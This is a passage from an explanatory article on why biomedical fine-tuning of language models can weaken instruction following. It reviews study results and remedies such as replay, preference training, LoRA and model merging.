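| Genomics analysis (GeneBench) | 20.4% | 21.6% | −31% |
| Laboratory protocols (LabWorkBench) | 55.8% | 63.2% | −5.3% |

This is the closest thing to a matched pair among frontier models, although OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained GPT-Rosalind or whether the two models are the same size. Two of the three gains are small. The product page, OpenAI's *Rosalind*, advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench without naming the model it is compared with. The table's figures give almost the same number:

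$$\frac{21.6 / 20.4}{1 - 0.31} \approx 1.53.$$

If the figure comes from there, it mostly reflects shorter outputs, which save money, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points. OpenAI wrote all three tests. They cover molecules and experiments, not patients, so they can't show whether similar training would help a model apply criteria to a medical record.

### Reasons to run a smaller model

A hospital may still have good reason to prefer a lower-scoring model that it can download and run on its own computers, because patient records then stay within the hospital. This matters most where the law or a data agreement forbids sending records to an outside company. Privacy requirements don't always rule out large commercial models, though. Wu and colleagues ran them on clinical text in environments that met US privacy rules, and many hospitals buy chatbots on similar terms.

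A downloaded model also stays the same until someone replaces it. Feng and colleagues could record only the date they queried OpenEvidence, because it has no version number. A drug company that has to explain next year how it classified a safety report needs to be able to run the same model again.

Cost depends on how much the hospital uses the model. Stored at two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, a 27-billion-parameter model 54, and DeepSeek-R1 about 1,340. The smallest fits on one of the larger ordinary graphics cards, while DeepSeek-R1 needs a rack of specialised ones. A local model can be cheap for processing millions of notes, but a clinic with a few questions a day would probably spend less on a cloud service, which also needs fewer staff to maintain.

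None of these advantages depends on medical training. A small general-purpose model with downloadable weights is just as private and stable, and costs the same to run at the same size. It may also perform better. In Yang's tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 67.4%, ahead of the larger MedGemma 27B at 64.8%. In Wu's tests without examples, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model scored 41.8 against MedGemma's 40.8. The Qwen3 model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so each token takes less computation, although it writes more tokens.

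A hospital could train a small model on its own examples for a narrow task, but starting with a medical model doesn't guarantee a better result. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two 4-billion-parameter models on practice questions from their collection. The medical model, MedGemma, improved from 42.0% to 57.3%, and the general-purpose Qwen3 improved from 43.8% to 62.2%.

MedGemma is still worth trying when a task needs a lot of medical knowledge and the prompt can include solved examples, since it did very well on Wu's tasks under those conditions. But it did worse than Gemma on lab reports, which is a reason for caution about using it to fill in forms. A hospital with a hundred labelled cases could test both models on them, provided that some of the cases lack information the form asks for.

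## Why biomedical training can weaken instruction following, and how to prevent it

Several of the medical models in these comparisons had about as much medical knowledge as the models they were trained from, or more, but did worse on tasks with detailed instructions. Researchers have proposed four explanations, and more than one can apply to the same model.

| Explanation | Observation that would confirm it | Evidence so far |
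|---|---|---|
| The parent already knows the material | Adding medical articles helps newer parents less than older ones, with everything else equal | Indirect, from two similar experiments on an old and a newer parent |
| Training on articles overwrites instruction following | An instruct model follows instructions less well after training on articles alone | Experiments show a loss in raw models, with less direct evidence for instruct models |
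| Training on exam questions narrows the form of answers | A model trained on exam questions gets worse at other kinds of answer, while a copy trained on the same facts in varied forms does not | Experiments show a loss after medical question-and-answer training, but the role of the narrow form is mostly inferred |
| The medical model never had the parent's later instruction, preference or reasoning training | Supplying that training closes the gap | One experiment, on one Japanese exam |

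The first explanation explains only why a model fails to improve. Learning nothing new from an article would not make a model worse at filling in a form, so one of the other three explanations must account for any decline.

### What the training losses leave out

A loss is the number that developers try to make as small as possible during training. Continued pretraining on an article with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ uses the same loss as ordinary pretraining:

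$$L_{\text{articles}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Supervised fine-tuning on a prompt $x$ counts only the tokens of the desired answer $y$:

$$L_{\text{answers}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Both sums cover only the tokens in the training data. Suppose two versions of a model predict PubMed abstracts equally well, but only one can still return a valid JSON object. Both have the same loss on the abstracts, so training doesn't favor the one that kept the skill. Each update changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can affect JSON output as a side effect. The skill may survive if the changes are small or happen not to affect it, but it may also disappear, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

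A falling loss doesn't guarantee that a model has learned useful medical knowledge, either. *MedLLM* (2026) tracks a model with 0.1 billion parameters as it trains on 1.26 billion tokens of medical text. Its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, roughly halved, but its accuracy on MedMCQA only rose from 26.5% to 26.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The model got better at predicting medical text but learned hardly any facts it could use in an exam. A larger model would probably retain more.

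### Instruction following before and after medical training

IFEval is the usual test of instruction following. Its prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or an answer in JSON. Comparing a model's IFEval score before and after medical training measures the damage much more directly than an exam does.

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models that could already follow instructions on about 534,000 medical examples, with answers from the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b. They kept each model's own chat format. IFEval scores fell by 17.6 to 31.4 points for four of the six models, including Gemma 3 27B and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus.

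The same training improved the models' medical answers. All six scored higher on HealthBench, and on clinical cases written by doctors, a panel of three AI judges preferred five of them to the models they were trained from. Some of the HealthBench gain came from longer answers. Adjusting for length reduced Apertus-70B's gain from 9.9 points to 4.6, and four of the six models still had statistically significant gains. A developer who looked only at the medical scores would still have judged the training successful.

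This is the strongest evidence that medical fine-tuning can damage instruction following, because each model started from a parent model that could follow instructions. It doesn't show that the medical content was responsible, because the team didn't fine-tune the same parents on an equal amount of non-medical material, which might have done the same harm.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, come closer to separating the two. They trained seven instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical data, and measured how each ability changed relative to the original:

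$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{score before}}.$$

The team's 28 benchmarks include IFEval and a test of how often a program can parse the model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest losses in both fields, even though half of its examples were general. Preference training with DPO caused smaller losses, and using it after supervised fine-tuning recovered part of what had been lost. The team concludes that forgetting doesn't depend on the new data being specialised, so medical content itself probably isn't the cause.

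They call a relative loss of 10% to 20% major and anything worse catastrophic. By that standard, all four large IFEval drops in the *MeditronFO* experiment were at least major. The smallest was 17.6 points, which is a relative loss of at least 17.6% because the maximum score is 100.

IFEval can also miss damage. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.7% higher on IFEval and 0.4% higher on a general-knowledge test, but its multilingual performance dropped by 16.4%. A good IFEval score therefore doesn't replace testing a model on the form it will have to fill in.

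### Training on research articles

Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) ran an early test of the second explanation in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*. They continued pretraining LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models, on PubMed abstracts and gave it five biomedical tests. With prompting alone, the average score fell from 44.2 to 41.7 for the 7B model and from 48.6 to 44.7 for the 13B model.

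Cheng et al. then fine-tuned the 7B models on the biomedical tasks. The version trained on abstracts now scored higher than the original (66.5 against 64.2). They concluded that the abstracts had added knowledge but damaged the model's ability to use it when prompted, and suspected that this was because the abstracts contained too few kinds of question and answer. However, the score on their direct test of medical knowledge rose only from 36.5 to 36.9, so most of the support for their conclusion comes from the fine-tuning result.

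Training on raw text from a specialised field doesn't always have this effect. The same kind of training on court opinions raised LLaMA's average score on legal tests from 34.2 to 35.0. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) likewise found only low to moderate forgetting after continued pretraining on specialised text, and slightly less in larger models.

LLaMA was also a pretrained model with no instruction training. Pretraining alone gives a model a weaker ability to answer prompts. The experiment shows damage to that ability, but it can't establish how much an instruct model such as BioMistral's parent would lose.

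### When the parent has already read the articles

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B in *Instruction Pre-Training*, again with PubMed abstracts and the same five tests. The table shows both sets of averages. "General instructions" are ordinary prompts and answers on many subjects.

| Added training | LLaMA 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 53.6 |
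| Raw abstracts | 41.7 | Not reported |
| General instructions | 43.3 | 58.6 |
| Raw abstracts and general instructions | 44.8 | 58.4 |
| Abstracts with added tasks, and general instructions | 47.3 | 61.3 |

Llama 3 gained 5.0 points from general instructions alone and 4.8 points from general instructions combined with raw abstracts, so adding the abstracts did not improve its score. With the older LLaMA, adding raw abstracts to the instructions had raised the score by another 1.5 points.

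We would expect this if Llama 3 had already learned most of what the abstracts could teach it. But Llama 3 differs from LLaMA in more than its pretraining data, and the abstracts may have taught it things that the five tests don't cover. A direct test would pretrain two base models that differ only in whether their data includes PubMed, then give both the same medical training. None of these teams ran such a test, which would be expensive.

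The *MeditronFO* results are mixed on this point. Medical fine-tuning raised Apertus-70B's average on exam-style questions by 5.28 points, but Gemma 3 27B's by only 0.58, which is within the margin of error. Gemma may already have known the material. But the two EuroLLM models in the study didn't improve either, so prior knowledge may not be the whole reason.

### Training on exam questions

A model trained on hundreds of thousands of multiple-choice questions may start to treat other prompts as multiple-choice questions too. This seems to have happened in the study of drug safety protocols, where some models invented a question and answered "D".

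There is good evidence that models absorb the exam format. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on standard medical exam sets could regenerate answer options that the researchers had removed from the questions. This shows that the models memorised the exams, but it doesn't show that they lost the ability to do other tasks.

*Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) gives a clearer example of how learning one form of answer can weaken a model's performance on another. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 95.5 after fine-tuning on a classification task. After the same model was trained on a second task that required longer answers, its F1 on the first task fell to 31.6, mostly because it marked far too many items as positive. Both tasks concerned patient records, so a change of subject can't explain the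 loss.

Two more results suggest that the model had not entirely lost the skill. A longer prompt for the classification task brought the F1 back up to 56.2 without further training. When the researchers reversed the order and taught classification last, the model scored 94.4 on it. The last task a model is trained on can dominate its behaviour, and a more explicit prompt may recover some of a skill that seemed lost.

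Fine-tuning can also shorten a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that after one round of ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B's answers to IFEval prompts shrank from an average of 1,721 characters to 572. Shorter answers can miss requirements that longer ones might have met. The paper suggests this as a possible reason for part of the IFEval decline but does not test it.

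Confirming the third explanation would require training two copies of the same parent model on the same medical facts, one using only exam questions and the other using varied tasks. Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama-2-7B. Training on exam questions made its written answers less complete, while training on encyclopedia-style entries made them more complete. But the two training sets differed in facts as well as format.

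### Why explanations can lower accuracy

A structured task usually requires a reason for each answer. In *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Kawakami, Suzuki and Iwasawa (2025) tested whether requiring an explanation changes how often a model is right. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and used questions from the 2018 to 2022 Japanese medical licensing exams. The prompt contained three solved examples and required either an answer alone or a step-by-step explanation followed by an answer. The table gives the percentage of exam points earned.

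| Model | Answer only | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, raw | 80.2 | 71.0 | −9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 80.2 | 82.2 | +2.0 |
| Raw, then medical pretraining | 86.7 | 83.4 | −3.3 |
| Raw, then preference training (RPO) | 83.8 | 80.7 | −3.1 |
| Raw, then medical pretraining and DPO | 86.8 | 84.8 | −2.0 |
| Raw, then medical pretraining and RPO | 86.8 | 86.8 | 0.0 |

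After medical pretraining, the model lost 3.3 points when it had to explain its answers. Kawakami and colleagues correctly present this as a weakness of models with continued pretraining alone, but the medical pretraining didn't cause it. The parent model lost 9.2 points before that training, and medical pretraining raised the score with explanations from 71.0 to 83.4.

The instruct version of the same Qwen model performed better when it explained its answers. This fits the fourth explanation, since the raw model had not been trained to write out useful reasoning before answering. Jeong and colleagues found something similar when they compared medical models built from raw models before and after showing them solved examples.

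To supply the missing training, Kawakami and colleagues used reasoning preference optimisation (RPO), a variant of DPO. For each older exam question they collected a verified explanation with the right answer, a response from the model that reached the right answer, and one that reached a wrong answer. They ranked them in that order and trained the model on pairs. If $y^+$ is the better response in a pair and $y^-$ the worse one, the DPO loss is

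$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the model before preference training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. It can fall even while the better response becomes less likely, provided that the worse one drops faster. RPO therefore adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the better response:

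$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha L_{\text{answers}}(y^+).$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 10, which puts heavy weight on keeping the good explanation likely. RPO eliminated the penalty for explaining, while plain DPO left 2.0 points of it.

Preference training restored the lost accuracy, at least on this exam. The training questions came from earlier years of the same licensing exam, so the model had trained on exactly the kind of explanation it needed. The medical pretraining text had also included those verified explanations, which may be why pretraining alone closed so much of the gap. The score counts only the final answer, so a model could get full marks with a poor explanation. Kawakami and colleagues didn't try ordinary instruction tuning after the medical pretraining, and it might have worked as well.

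### Mixing general text back in

The losses have no term for abilities that are absent from the data, so the simplest remedy is to put those abilities back into the data. Researchers call this replay. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BioMamba*, continued the pretraining of five Mamba2 models, which use a different architecture from Llama's, on 80% PubMed abstracts, 10% general web text and 10% Wikipedia. In effect, they minimised

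$$0.8\,L_{\text{PubMed}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{web}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{Wikipedia}},$$

so getting worse at ordinary web text now increased the loss. On six general tests, each model stayed within 3 percentage points of its parent on every test, and the average change at each size was between −0.51 and +0.58 points. The models also became better at predicting PubMed text. Perplexity on it fell from 5.67 to 5.28 for the largest, which has 2.7 billion parameters.

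The mixture may not fully explain the result, because Yue and colleagues also used very low learning rates, which peaked between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ depending on the model. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and small updates limit forgetting regardless of the training data.

BioMamba is also weak evidence about instruction following, because it was built from base models without instruction training. The general tests compared the probabilities of fixed continuations, so no model had to follow an instruction. Including Wikipedia and web pages in the training mixture would protect a model's ability to predict that kind of text, but protecting its ability to fill in a form would require examples of prompts with correctly formatted answers.

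Most developers can't replay the instruction data behind models like Llama because the companies haven't released it, but they can use the original model to generate a substitute. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) describes adding text that the original model generates from an empty prompt. In its experiment, standard fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 32,000 medical reasoning examples improved the model's medical knowledge but made it worse at mathematics and at correcting its own mistakes. With the synthetic text mixed in, the model lost less of these abilities and learned the medical tasks better than with the competing methods.

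Replay doesn't always work. In experiments by Thede and colleagues, half of the fine-tuning examples were general, but the models still lost earlier abilities. Changing the data mixture improved some abilities and worsened others. Med42-v2's fine-tuning data also included general examples, yet its 70B version did much worse than its parent model on long clinical tasks.

### Adding tasks to the articles

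Another remedy is to add exercises to each article. In the 2023 experiment with LLaMA, the researchers searched abstracts for patterns they could turn into tasks. They used the title as the answer to a request for a summary, and turned two sentences joined by "therefore" into a question about whether one follows from the other. Training on raw abstracts gave an average score of 41.7. Adding these tasks raised it to 44.3, about the same as the original LLaMA, and adding general instructions as well raised it to 47.3.

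With Llama 3, this pattern matching no longer helped. The model averaged 58.8, almost the same as with general instructions alone. Cheng, Gu and colleagues instead fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model to read a passage and write roughly five questions and answers about it. Llama 3 trained on abstracts with these tasks averaged 61.3, nearly 3 points more than Llama 3 trained on raw abstracts with general instructions, and did better on all five tests. On the US medical licensing exam questions, however, it scored 38.0, below the original Llama 3's 40.6.

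*IKnow* (2025) applies a related idea by formatting the pretraining exercises themselves as instruction-response pairs. It reports promising gains in question answering, but only for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

The Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B model in the study of adverse event reports almost certainly comes from *Instruction Pre-Training*. Heckmann and colleagues name QuantFactory as its developer, and QuantFactory's *medicine-Llama3-8B-GGUF* is a set of compressed copies whose page links to the 2023 and 2024 papers. According to the original model card, instruction-pretrain's *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024), the developers built the model from Llama3-8B, and it needs no prompt template.

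The model that copied questions back and left out justifications had therefore already received one of the remedies. It was also built from the raw Llama 3, so it lacked the instruction and preference training that Meta gave the instruct version. Heckmann and colleagues suggest that biomedical training can degrade instruction following, citing tests by Dada and colleagues. They tested no parent model, so this is an inference. Missing instruction training would explain the same failures at least as well. The added tasks were also short questions about a single abstract, which are poor preparation for a ten-question assessment with a running total.

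### Changing fewer parameters

LoRA should limit forgetting because it restricts how the model can change. It adds a product of two much thinner matrices to a matrix of original parameters $W$, which stays fixed:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \gamma AB.$$

The rank is the number of columns in $A$, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, using Llama-2-7B. It measured forgetting as the drop in the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After instruction tuning on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 and a LoRA model of rank 64 averaged 0.509.

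LoRA also learned less than full fine-tuning. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the best LoRA model solved 22.4% of programming problems, while the fully trained model solved 26.3%. On mathematics, LoRA at the highest rank forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. So LoRA mostly lets a developer choose how much learning to give up in order to reduce forgetting.

Later work has made LoRA's advantage look less dependable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, but that it could forget more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA still caused a substantial drop in earlier abilities. A penalty for changing important parameters reduced this drop by about 4 percentage points, and a stronger penalty reduced it further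 but slowed learning.

These results may not carry over to instruction following. Biderman and colleagues used three tests, all multiple-choice, and took the answers from the model's probabilities, so a model could lose the ability to return a valid table and still get the same score.

### Merging the medical model with an instruct model

Developers can also train the medical knowledge and the instruction following separately and then add them together. This is one form of model merging. They take the raw parent, train it on medical text, and work out how much each parameter changed. They then apply that change to the instruct version of the same parent:

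$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{instruct}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{medical}} - \theta_{\text{raw}}).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much of the medical change to use. Suppose a model had only two parameters, with these values:

| Model | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Raw parent | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Instruct version | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Medical version of the raw parent | 1.1 | 2.6 |
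| Merged, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Merged, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.45 | 2.4 |

Medical training added 0.1 to the first parameter and 0.6 to the second. Adding the whole change to the instruct version gives 1.5 and 2.7, and adding half of it gives 1.45 and 2.4. A developer can test several values of $\lambda$ on a few labelled cases without retraining the model.

The method works best when the two kinds of training mostly change different parameters. If medical training had lowered the first parameter by 0.4, the full sum would have brought it back to 1.0 and cancelled the change from instruction training.

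*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) does the same calculation in a different order. It adds the difference between the instruct and raw models to a further-pretrained raw model, which gives an identical result when $\lambda$ is 1. For Llama 3, the merged models beat instruct models that were further pretrained directly by an average of 4 points after 500 million new tokens and 5 points after a billion. This is some of the better evidence that further pretraining harms an instruct model, although the experiment wasn't about medicine. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), a paper on oil-well drilling reports, uses the same idea with LoRA, training the added parameters on the raw model and attaching them to the instruct model.

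Medical developers have more often started from an instruct model, trained it on articles, and then merged the result with the original. Doll and colleagues did this with their German models using SLERP, which interpolates between two sets of parameters along an arc instead of a straight line. An AI judge preferred the merged Qwen2.5-7B to the original instruct model in 66% of comparisons. But it preferred the original 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to the merged version, and the team suspects that the merging settings didn't suit the larger size.

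Merging also brought new faults. Of 216 answers from the smaller Mistral model, 12 mixed languages before the medical training and 207 did after training and merging. The merged 7B models also tended to write longer answers. Doll and colleagues left the unmerged models out of these comparisons because the task required instruction following. The results therefore show how well the finished models worked, but not how much of the lost ability merging restored.

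BioMistral allows a more direct check because its developers also released versions merged with its parent model. In tests by Dada and colleagues, the version merged with the DARE method scored at least 2 points higher than plain BioMistral on both short and long clinical tasks. But it was worse than plain BioMistral at noticing that an answer was missing from a patient's record, and barely better than the parent. The parent had little of this skill, so blending the two models couldn't restore it.
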